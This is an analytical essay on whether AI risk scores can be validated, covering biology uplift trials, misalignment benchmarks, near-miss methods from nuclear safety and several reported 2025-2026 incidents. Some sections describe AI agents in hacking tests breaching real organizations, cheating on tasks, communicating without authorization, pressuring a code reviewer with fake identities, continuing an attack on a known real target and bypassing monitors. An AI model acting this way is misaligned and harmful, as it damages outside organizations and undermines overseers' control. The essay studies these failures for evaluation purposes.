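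AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, a long virology task on which novices scored 58 percent without it and 53 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because all participants received the published paper behind the task, so those without AI didn't have to find it. Uplift therefore depends on what people already have as well as on the model. (The researchers also left out part of the instructions for this task by mistake.)

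The study has other weaknesses. The written results come from only ten people, who alternated between conditions in a fixed pattern instead of being randomly assigned. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, and a few found questions from two of the benchmarks online. About 90 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, but some may have had trouble without mentioning it.

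Novices also trusted their answers too much. Those who said they were completely certain were right about 45 percent of the time with AI and 35 percent without it. A confident mistake that loses one question on a written test can waste weeks in a laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) give the full results of the Active Site trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

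The participants used a harmless virus for five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and nobody in the laboratory could help them. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

The forecasters later learned that four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The researchers had chosen this comparison as the main outcome before the trial. The risk ratio, meaning one success rate divided by the other, was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

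The trial was too small for such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few of the internet group finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A doubling would mean that about 12 percent of novices with AI could complete the core tasks instead of 6.6 percent, a difference that would matter a great deal to a regulator.

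Results on easier tasks and partial progress are more informative, and they slightly favor AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group (p = 0.059). When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one. The result suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using those AI models.

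The table puts the two studies on the same scale. The laboratory odds ratio is calculated from the published counts.

| Novices' task | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and coding at a computer | About 5% | Over 17% | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.78 | 0.20 to 3.0 |

Uplift on computer tasks seems to have overstated uplift in the laboratory. The intervals overlap a little, but by a rough calculation, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time if AI had the same effect on both kinds of task. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so a difference in models probably doesn't explain the gap, though the participants and tasks did differ.

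CAST suggests one reason why written biology tests may be a bad guide to how an AI model affects someone's laboratory skill, even if scores and skill are strongly correlated across people. Training improves both, so people who answer the questions well are probably better than average in a laboratory. But an AI model can raise someone's score without giving them any of that training.

### Wrong advice or unpracticed hands

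*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyzes the trial participants' conversations and notebooks. It looks at one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right materials at a computer before doing the physical work. Its findings point to a different problem from the one some readers of the trial identified, which was that AI models can't supply tacit knowledge, the kind of skill people acquire only through practice.

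By the new count, only 29 people in the AI group made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, so with only 12 successes, the physical work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that a good number then used the wrong ones.

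If better advice had led all 60 people who requested any materials to an approach that could work, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Participants without AI may have made similar mistakes, so the errors alone don't prove that the models made anyone worse off. But finishing this task was the only one of the 22 steps on which the AI group fell behind.

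Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts, so we can't take the trial's result as a description of current models. We also can't assume that the improvement will show up in the laboratory, because checking a model's advice against old conversations is itself a kind of written test.

Researchers also dispute how much tacit knowledge matters. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so people's inexperience is a weak protection. The cell-growing task gives their argument some support, because more than half of the internet group succeeded at it even though Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find it hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. But very few participants in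 either group completed the full set of tasks, despite having a working laboratory and eight weeks, which counts against the argument.

Britain's AI Security Institute has found a larger effect. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. This is consistent with the Active Site trial, because writing a feasible plan is a different task from carrying it out. No randomized laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published.

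### Why newer trials are slow to arrive

According to a METR researcher who helped run the Active Site trial, companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. But the trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and four leading models came out while it was running. Preparation had already taken up part of four people's time for more than a year.

A METR researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year to validate the benchmarks that companies can run on every model in between. Finding people who can organize such a trial is apparently a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark.

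Repeated trials would bring AI testing closer to the way medical researchers validate surrogates. Each trial would provide one comparison between a change in benchmark scores and a change in laboratory success. Two trials a year would provide ten comparisons in five years. By then, the relationship between scores and success might have changed, because newer models could help people in different ways, such as by watching their work through a camera.

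The proposal also assumes that a company can correct a mistake after release. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than its benchmarks suggested, the company can tighten the safeguards if it runs the model itself, but not if people have already downloaded the weights. METR's researcher recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good safeguards take months to develop.

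Trials can underestimate or overestimate real-world risk. Participants may need more practice to use a model well, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Attackers might spend longer learning to use the models than the volunteers did, but they might also lack the equipped laboratory that the volunteers were given.

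### From the laboratory to an attack

There are no data on the step from laboratory success to an attack. In the Active Site trial, participants did not have to obtain materials, build a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. They also had no reason to hide their work and, presumably, no intent to carry out an attack.

An older case shows that skilled people can fail to cause the harm they intend. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, buildings and scientifically trained members, and tried several times in the early 1990s to kill people with biological agents, apparently without killing anyone. It also made nerve agents, and killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Evaluators who tested the members' general scientific ability might have overestimated the biological danger. If they had tested only biology, they would have missed the chemical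 threat.

According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. Trials of people using chatbots would be a poor proxy for that danger because they measure what people can do with a model, not what an agent would do without being asked.

Another objection is that researchers have been testing the wrong people. Novices are so far from being able to build a weapon that even large uplift may leave them harmless, while a trained biologist may lack only one piece of knowledge. Experts can also recognize the kind of bad advice that caused many of the novices to fail. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from an experienced researcher at an army laboratory.

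Whether this objection succeeds depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that over some long period 1,000 novices and 10 trained biologists attempt an attack, and that each novice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and each biologist a 1 in 100 chance. We would then expect 0.01 successful attacks from the novices and 0.1 from the biologists. A model that doubled the biologists' chances would add as much risk as one that multiplied the novices' chances by 11. But if each novice's chance were 1 in 5,000, novices would already be the greater danger because there are so many of them.

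METR's researcher agrees that the trial directly tested only one threat model and that studies of experts are necessary. Those studies will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer supervision, since it could produce dangerous knowledge. He still considers the novice trial informative about other threats, partly because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. This is a reasonable guess, but it is again an inference from a correlation between scores.

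### Two tests of misalignment that agree

Tests for misalignment, behavior that conflicts with what a model's developers or users intend, also use proxies. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates artificial multi-turn conversations designed to draw a model into deceiving people, assisting misuse, undermining human oversight or protecting itself from being changed. WildChat contains ordinary conversations, many very short, so one might expect models to rank differently on the two.

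After checking WildChat against OpenAI's production rates, Sheahan and Carroll compared it with Petri. They ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned content in each reply. Eleven of those models also appeared on a published chart of Petri scores, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names from release dates.

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.97, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both. If there were no ties, these figures mean that one model's rank differed by two places, two models' ranks differed by one, and the other eight models had the same rank in both sets.

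One of two explanations Sheahan and Carroll offer for the agreement is that a model's behavior in ordinary conversations may reflect a general trait that also affects what it does when the stakes are high. If so, an inexpensive test on everyday conversations could help identify models that are likely to deceive people or resist oversight.

Their more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends heavily on everyday faults. A model may lose points for making things up, following instructions too readily or being overconfident, and these faults are far more common than sabotage. The two rankings would then agree because both measure a model's general quality, and we could learn little from either about rare, serious misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is correct.

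To test whether everyday and high-stakes behavior have a common cause, researchers could recalculate the Petri scores using only serious behavior, such as deliberate deception or attempts to avoid oversight, and compare the new ranking with WildChat's. A high correlation would favor a common cause. If the correlation disappeared, the everyday faults in the original scores probably produced it, unless serious behavior was so rare that the new scores were mostly noise.

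Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. Both sets of scores followed a similar trend over time, and any two measures that improve as companies release new models will rank a mixed group of old and new models in much the same order. A fairer comparison would use models released at about the same time, but the two sets had only 11 models in common, so dividing them by date would leave very small groups.

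Whichever explanation is right, agreement between the two tests doesn't show that either predicts real-world harm. In both, a language model reads text and decides whether another model behaved badly, and nobody has compared either ranking with harm from high-stakes misbehavior. Similarly, two heart monitors would have agreed almost perfectly about the irregular beats of the patients in CAST, and both would have shown an improvement even though the drugs increased the patients' risk of death.

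Safety training could cause a similar failure. Suppose a company trains a model until graders find few faults in its replies, but the training also teaches the model to behave well only where someone is likely to check. Its WildChat and Petri scores could both improve while its conduct elsewhere got worse. The tests would remain highly correlated, because the training had changed both scores in the same direction. Detecting this would require evidence from outside both tests, such as records of what models did during real security incidents.

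## Near misses and smaller incidents as partial evidence

Developers have begun to publish records of that kind. Between September 2025 and July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organizations in several incidents, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. The published accounts mention no deaths, but the incidents could be evidence about catastrophic risk if they were near misses.

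A near miss is an event that went part of the way along a path to serious harm and then stopped. To judge how far it went, we first have to define the path. Suppose the path to a catastrophic loss of control has five steps: an agent does something its operators don't want, escapes the environment meant to contain it, avoids detection, gains lasting control of important systems, and uses them in a way that kills people. An agent that escapes from a test and works unnoticed for a week has completed three steps, even if it hurts nobody. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account has done more harm but completed none of these steps.

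The path also determines which score a near miss can test. The escaped agent is a near miss for loss of control, but it provides no evidence about whether a chatbot would help a biologist make a weapon.

### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

In September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio went through nearly the same sequence of failures that melted part of the core at Three Mile Island 18 months later. Davis-Besse's core was unharmed because the reactor was running at low power and operators noticed the stuck relief valve after about 20 minutes.

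The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program after that accident. The Lewis review group had recommended in 1978 that engineers analyze such events with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains, plant owners must report certain events, and reviewers screen out about 85 percent of the reports in a first review. If an event needs detailed analysis, analysts adjust the plant's risk model to match what happened and recalculate the chance of damage to the reactor core.

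For an event that disrupts the plant, such as a power cut, the result is the conditional core damage probability:

CCDP = P(core damage | the event that occurred)

The analysts set the failure probability of whatever failed to 1 and leave everything that worked at its usual probability of failing. If a fault is discovered before it disrupts anything, the analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the calculated probability of core damage, or the increase in it, is at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000 or more, it counts as a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

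On August 10, 2020, a windstorm damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, both emergency diesel generators supplied power, and outside power returned after about 25 hours. Debris also clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators had to bypass it. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) put the conditional core damage probability at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 1,250. About 35 percent of that came from one hypothetical sequence in which both generators failed, both high-pressure systems for adding water to the reactor failed, and operators could not restore power within 30 minutes. The event was the first precursor above 1 in 10,000 that the NRC had identified since 2012.

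The figure depends heavily on assumptions about portable backup generators and pumps that the operators never needed. Without credit for this equipment, the figure would have been about ten times higher. Limited data suggested that the portable equipment was 2 to 10 times as likely to fail as permanent equipment, and the analysts assumed 3 times. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gave a preliminary estimate of 1 in 1,000, which would have made the storm a significant precursor.

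Analysts can use precursors to check a risk estimate even when no accident has occurred. Suppose reactors run for a combined 1,000 years without a core melt, and the probabilities that each precursor would have led to one add up to 0.02 (invented figures). That suggests about one core melt in 50,000 reactor-years. If the owners had claimed one in a million reactor-years, the claim would look badly wrong.

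A near miss can therefore count against a catastrophic-risk score before any catastrophe happens. But it tests only the part of the path to catastrophe that actually occurred. The storm and the clogged strainer were observed, but the probabilities of the later failures come from a risk model much like the one that produced the original estimate. If both models leave out a way for the two generators to fail together, the score and the CCDP will both be too low.

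### Heinrich's triangle

A cruder method, which needs no risk model, counts small events and assumes that large ones occur in proportion to them. The best-known version is in Herbert Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

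Applied to AI, the calculation would be

expected catastrophes = recorded small events × catastrophes per small event / share of small events recorded

Nobody knows the ratio of catastrophes to small incidents. This matters less when comparing two models, because the ratio cancels out if it is the same for both. A model with half as many unauthorized intrusions would then have half the risk of catastrophe. The comparison requires that small incidents and catastrophes have the same causes, that the ratio between them is stable, and that people report small incidents equally thoroughly for both models.

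Minor injuries and major accidents had different causes at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. But preventing falls doesn't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. People often apply Heinrich's ratio more broadly than he did, since later editions of his book applied it to accidents of the same kind involving the same person.

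When an incident count combines hazards with different fatality rates, a change in the mix can make expected deaths rise even as the count falls. Suppose a factory has 1,000 slips a year, of which 1 in 1,000 is fatal, and 20 chemical leaks, of which 1 in 20 is fatal. That makes 1,020 incidents and two expected deaths. The next year, better flooring halves the slips and poor maintenance doubles the leaks. Incidents fall by 47 percent, to 540, but expected deaths rise to 2.5.

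Reporting can also distort the ratio, because a company can more easily leave a sprained wrist out of its records than a death. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found that deaths in Finnish construction tended to be more common when recorded non-fatal accidents were less common. Changes in reporting or in the type of work could explain this.

Some evidence also supports the triangle. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments over 13 years and found that less severe injuries helped predict later deaths. Mines share many hazards and have the same legal duty to report injuries, so the method's assumptions are more plausible there than across a whole economy. Counts of small events seem most useful for predicting larger events of the same type.

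### Four sets of AI incidents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organizations. Anthropic describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A handful of intrusions succeeded and the attackers stole data, but Anthropic gives no estimate of the damage. The model sometimes overstated or invented findings, so the attackers had to check them.

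The second case occurred in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's tests of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model. The agents obtained limited private data and access credentials, and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

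Smaller events of the same kind preceded the Hugging Face breach. Agents in training left unauthorized messages for one another starting May 12 and had reached the internet without permission by May 26. On July 4, their activity caused an outage of an internal service. A team had seen some of this in late May, but the people who responded to the outage did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warnings.

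METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings in May and June fall outside that period.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a malicious program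 ran on 15 outside systems. Two of the organizations did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

The fourth case comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

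Seventeen of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). The other two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 percent). If the runs were independent, a difference this large between the two rates would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But they were not independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. AISI says most of the 19 actions belong to one sustained line of activity, so they are much weaker evidence than 19 separate events would be.

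### What the developers had said beforehand

The next table compares the incidents with what the developer had said about the model involved, or about a close predecessor.

| Incident and model | Earlier assessment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, version of Claude not named | Anthropic expected cyber abilities to keep growing | Predicted in kind but not in scale |
| Hugging Face, unreleased OpenAI model | None published | Not addressed |
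| Breach of an organization, Claude Opus 4.7 | Sabotage risk of Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" | Not contradicted, but smaller breaches not addressed |
| Breach of an organization and 17 of AISI's 19 actions, Claude Mythos 5 | Alignment risk "very low" | Not contradicted, but smaller breaches not addressed |
| Breach of an organization, unreleased Anthropic model | None published | Not addressed |

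The first verdict depends on the company's own account after the event. Anthropic says its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but that how quickly they developed at scale stood out. It had also found an earlier, less automated case of AI-assisted hacking in June 2025. The company did not publish a probability for a campaign like this one or name the model version, so nobody can check a particular score against the campaign.

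The incidents don't contradict the "very low" rating, because it refers to the risk of catastrophic harm and no catastrophe followed. The rating also includes no estimate of how many smaller breaches to expect, so it would have been compatible with none or with fifty. A developer could fix this by publishing a forecast for near misses alongside each rating, such as "less than a 5 percent chance that this model gains unauthorized access to an outside system during a year of testing". If such forecasts were wrong, outcomes could show it within a year or two.

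The incidents are more informative about the reasoning behind the ratings. In assessing Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risk of sabotage. The company's review of the three breaches likewise found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The models were trying to complete their assigned tasks, and in most cases they wrongly believed the real systems were part of the exercise. But Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognizing it had reached a real company. An assessment can therefore be right about a model's goals and still miss a way the model could do harm.

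*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a reader's critique posted on the forum LessWrong before the July disclosures, argues that some of the card's verdicts, including the "very low" rating for alignment risk, are more confident than its methods warrant. It doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, and the later incidents don't show that either.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, says that the company had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the full rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic finished identifying the three breaches on the same day the card was dated, so the card is very unlikely to have taken them into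 account.

Anthropic made the change to "low" on September 1, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and attributed it to the incident disclosures. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 later, so nothing about that model can have prompted the change.

Whether one step up was the right response depends on how much more likely the incidents would be if the models were dangerous. Suppose a model that could cause a catastrophe has a 60 percent chance of an incident like these in a badly configured test, and a harmless model has a 30 percent chance. An incident would then double the odds that the model was dangerous, from, say, 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. If almost any capable model would behave this way in such a test, the incident would hardly change the odds. Anthropic hasn't published figures of this sort, and the words it uses don't correspond to fixed probabilities. The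 summary of the Mythos 5 card mistakenly gave the risk as "low" until Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on June 25.

### What tests without safeguards can show

All these incidents except the espionage campaign happened in tests, under different conditions from those of released products. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards. Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, although the models still had their safety training. AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately allowed internet access. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules.

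These differences probably matter a great deal. OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A hundredfold drop would reduce a behavior from 1 in 100 runs to 1 in 10,000. With a million similar tasks a day, that would still be 100 cases daily, though few customers give an agent a nearly impossible hacking task.

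OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim deserves some caution because the company made its monitor better at detecting this kind of behavior after studying the incident. A better test would use a kind of incident that the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

The results therefore can't be read as failure rates for released models. But developers must run powerful models internally before release, and the model's unreleased status did not make the people at Hugging Face any safer. An accurate score for a released product could still leave out the risk from testing it.

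### From these incidents to a catastrophic-risk score

The case that smaller and larger incidents share causes is strongest within the OpenAI incident, where the agents' unauthorized messages and internet access in May and June were early versions of what they did in July. OpenAI traces the behavior to cheating on tasks, persistence when tasks seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized message board.

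This suggests that similar agents could do more harm if they had a harder task or access to more important systems. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model would secretly work against its developer. The espionage campaign involved a third path to harm, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

There is little reason to expect the ratio of small incidents to large ones to stay stable. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing a real target, while the newest of Anthropic's three models stopped, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. The share of incidents that become serious will fall if newer models do stop more often, but it could rise if they are also better at deceiving human reviewers.

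Reporting is even less consistent. Mother Jones, citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most of the results are unpublished, and none of the incidents is known to have caused tangible harm. OpenAI announced on September 16, 2026, that it would begin reporting misaligned behavior, so the public count of incidents may rise sharply even if models behave no worse. A developer that searches 141,006 test runs will also find more incidents than one that never looks, so comparing developers by their published counts would penalize the more careful one.

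Analyzing each event as the NRC does would avoid some of these problems, because it asks how close one event came to catastrophe rather than how many events there were. For the malicious code in AISI's test, the calculation might be

P(catastrophe | attempt) = P(reviewer approves) × P(code spreads widely, given approval) × P(catastrophe, given spread)

Suppose the probabilities are 2 percent, 10 percent and 1 in 1,000. Their product is 2 in a million, just above the NRC's threshold for a precursor. Researchers could measure the approval rate by sending harmless but suspicious code to reviewers who had agreed to take part, and records of past attacks could help them estimate the chance that the code spreads. The last probability would still be a guess. If it were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the estimated chance of the same failed attempt leading to a catastrophe would be 100 times as high.

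## Whether a score can be valid when no outcome exists to check it

Every catastrophic-risk score depends on a guess at some probability that nobody knows, such as the chance that a piece of malicious code in a public project would cause a catastrophe. Psychometricians have argued since the 1950s about whether a test can be valid when there is no adequate outcome to check it against, and four of their positions lead to quite different conclusions about such a score.

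To compare them, suppose a model refuses 97 percent of prompts that ask for help with biological weapons, and its developer concludes from this score that the model is unlikely to contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

### Dropping the claim

The psychologist Anne Anastasi stated the strictest position, that to claim a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation" (quoted in Cronbach and Meehl, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, 1955). Cronbach and Meehl add that elsewhere in the same article she accepted that people could interpret a test without treating any one outcome as the criterion. The psychologists Spiker and McCandless wanted to replace validation with a list of how strongly a test predicts other observable things.

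The list for the refusal score might include a red team's success rate and the refusal rate in deployment logs. The developer could publish the 97 percent as a "refusal rate on weapons prompts" but would have to drop the conclusion about attacks, because only a record of attacks could support or refute it, and none exists.

This position describes the evidence accurately, but officials must still allow or forbid a release, whatever the score is called. They will wonder what the refusal rate implies about attacks, and if nobody examines that inference openly, they will make it by intuition. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about counselors, who often have to predict behavior in situations for which nobody has measured a correlation.

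They also doubted that the criterion always deserves more trust than the test. In their example, a psychologist takes counting the dots in a figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter, which is no better evidence of rigidity than counting dots.

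### Building a network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for cases where no available criterion fully captures the property of interest. The researcher says what the test measures, then sets out a "nomological network" of laws that connect the property to other properties and to things people can observe. The researcher then tests the network's predictions.

Suppose a psychological test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students also mind failing. If it also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with students' career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation, even though none of these observations is the criterion for anxiety.

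For the refusal score, the proposed property might be unwillingness to help with biological weapons. If the score measures that, a copy of the model without safety training should score much lower, and rewording or translating the prompts should change the score little. The model should also answer ordinary biology questions, because a model that refuses those too may just be overcautious.

Cronbach and Meehl describe another check that suits AI well. If coaching raises pupils' scores on a test of intellectual ability but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of that ability. Similarly, a developer might train a model on prompts like those in a refusal test. If the model's score rises but red teams get as much help from it as before, the score is a poor measure of its unwillingness to help with harmful requests.

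Validity can be a matter of degree. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition is not creativity, so at least 16 percent of the variation in scores is irrelevant. The test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, which suggests that at least 36 percent is relevant. The relevant share is therefore probably between 36 and 84 percent. Researchers could set similar limits for a refusal score from its correlations with general knowledge and with red-team results.

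Repeated failures of the predictions would refute the interpretation of the score, but a single failure is ambiguous. When two tests of the same property disagree, the fault may be in either test or in the idea of the property, and scientists have some freedom to choose which of these to revise. A developer could use that freedom to protect a favorite score for a long time.

A more serious problem for the weapons score is that its network lacks a well-tested theory connecting refusal rates to attacks. Physicists can discuss the sun's temperature without putting a thermometer in it because a well-tested theory connects it to temperatures they can measure. Cronbach and Meehl insist on public steps of inference that lead to observations, and warn that "Rationalization is not construct validation." By their standard, evidence could support reading the 97 percent as unwillingness to help, but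 it doesn't yet support reading it as a low risk of catastrophe.

### Checking an argument link by link

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as a judgment about how people interpret scores and act on them, rather than as a property of the test. If small samples, bad criteria or a narrow range of scores rule out a criterion study, which would check scores against outcomes, validation must rely more on other evidence. Together, that evidence must make a "compelling argument" for the interpretation and use.

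He warns that tests can have the same two faults as criteria, deficiency and contamination. One form of contamination is "construct-irrelevant easiness", which occurs, for example, when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. A model whose training data included the weapons prompts has the same unfair advantage.

Kane, another measurement theorist, asks test users to write out their argument as a series of inferences and check each one. The usual steps are scoring, generalization from the test items to similar ones, extrapolation from the test to the world, and a decision. The table applies these steps to the refusal score and splits extrapolation into two.

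| Inference | Claim | Finding that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Replies marked as refusals contain no useful help | Biologists find useful help in some of them |
| Generalization | The model refuses other weapons prompts about as often | It refuses only 70 percent of a new set |
| Extrapolation to attackers | Determined attackers get little help | A red team gets complete answers within a week |
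| Extrapolation to catastrophe | Less help means fewer mass-casualty attacks | Attacks are as common where models refuse as where they help |
| Decision | The risk is low enough for release | The expected harm of release exceeds the benefits |

A skeptic will suspect that a clever developer could write an argument like this for any score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the general form of such arguments as

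M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the assumptions, and I is the conclusion. With strong enough assumptions, any conclusion follows. A developer who assumes that models with high refusal rates never contribute to attacks can validly deduce from the 97 percent that the model won't contribute to one.

The developer can also revise the argument after every bad result. If a trial shows that the model helps novices, the developer can say that novices were never the threat, and if it shows that the model helps experts, the developer can say that they might have succeeded anyway.

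Defenders reply that each link can fail separately. If a red team gets complete answers, that link fails and so does the argument, however accurate the scoring was. Writing down the links also shows how much the argument depends on the weakest one. If five links each have a 90 percent chance of being sound, and these chances are independent, the chance that all five are sound is about 59 percent. If the chance for one link is only 30 percent, the chance for all five falls to about 20 percent.

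The reply works for links that an experiment could refute, provided that the developer says in advance which findings would refute them. It doesn't work for the link between attackers and catastrophe, because there are no attacks to test it. But on Kane's account, an interpretation that involves doubtful inferences is not valid, so missing evidence counts against the score. The last step of Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure likewise limits the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and the argument-based approach can be used to defend any score only if people skip that step. A developer who took it could say that the model gives red teams little help, but not that catastrophe is unlikely.

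*The end of construct validity*, a 2009 chapter by the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and others, raises a separate objection. Early chemists explained burning by a substance they called phlogiston. If validity depends on the strength of the evidence at the time, then interpretations of phlogiston measurements were valid until chemists refuted the theory, even though phlogiston never existed. Similarly, a refusal score could be valid this year and invalid next year without any change in the test or the model.

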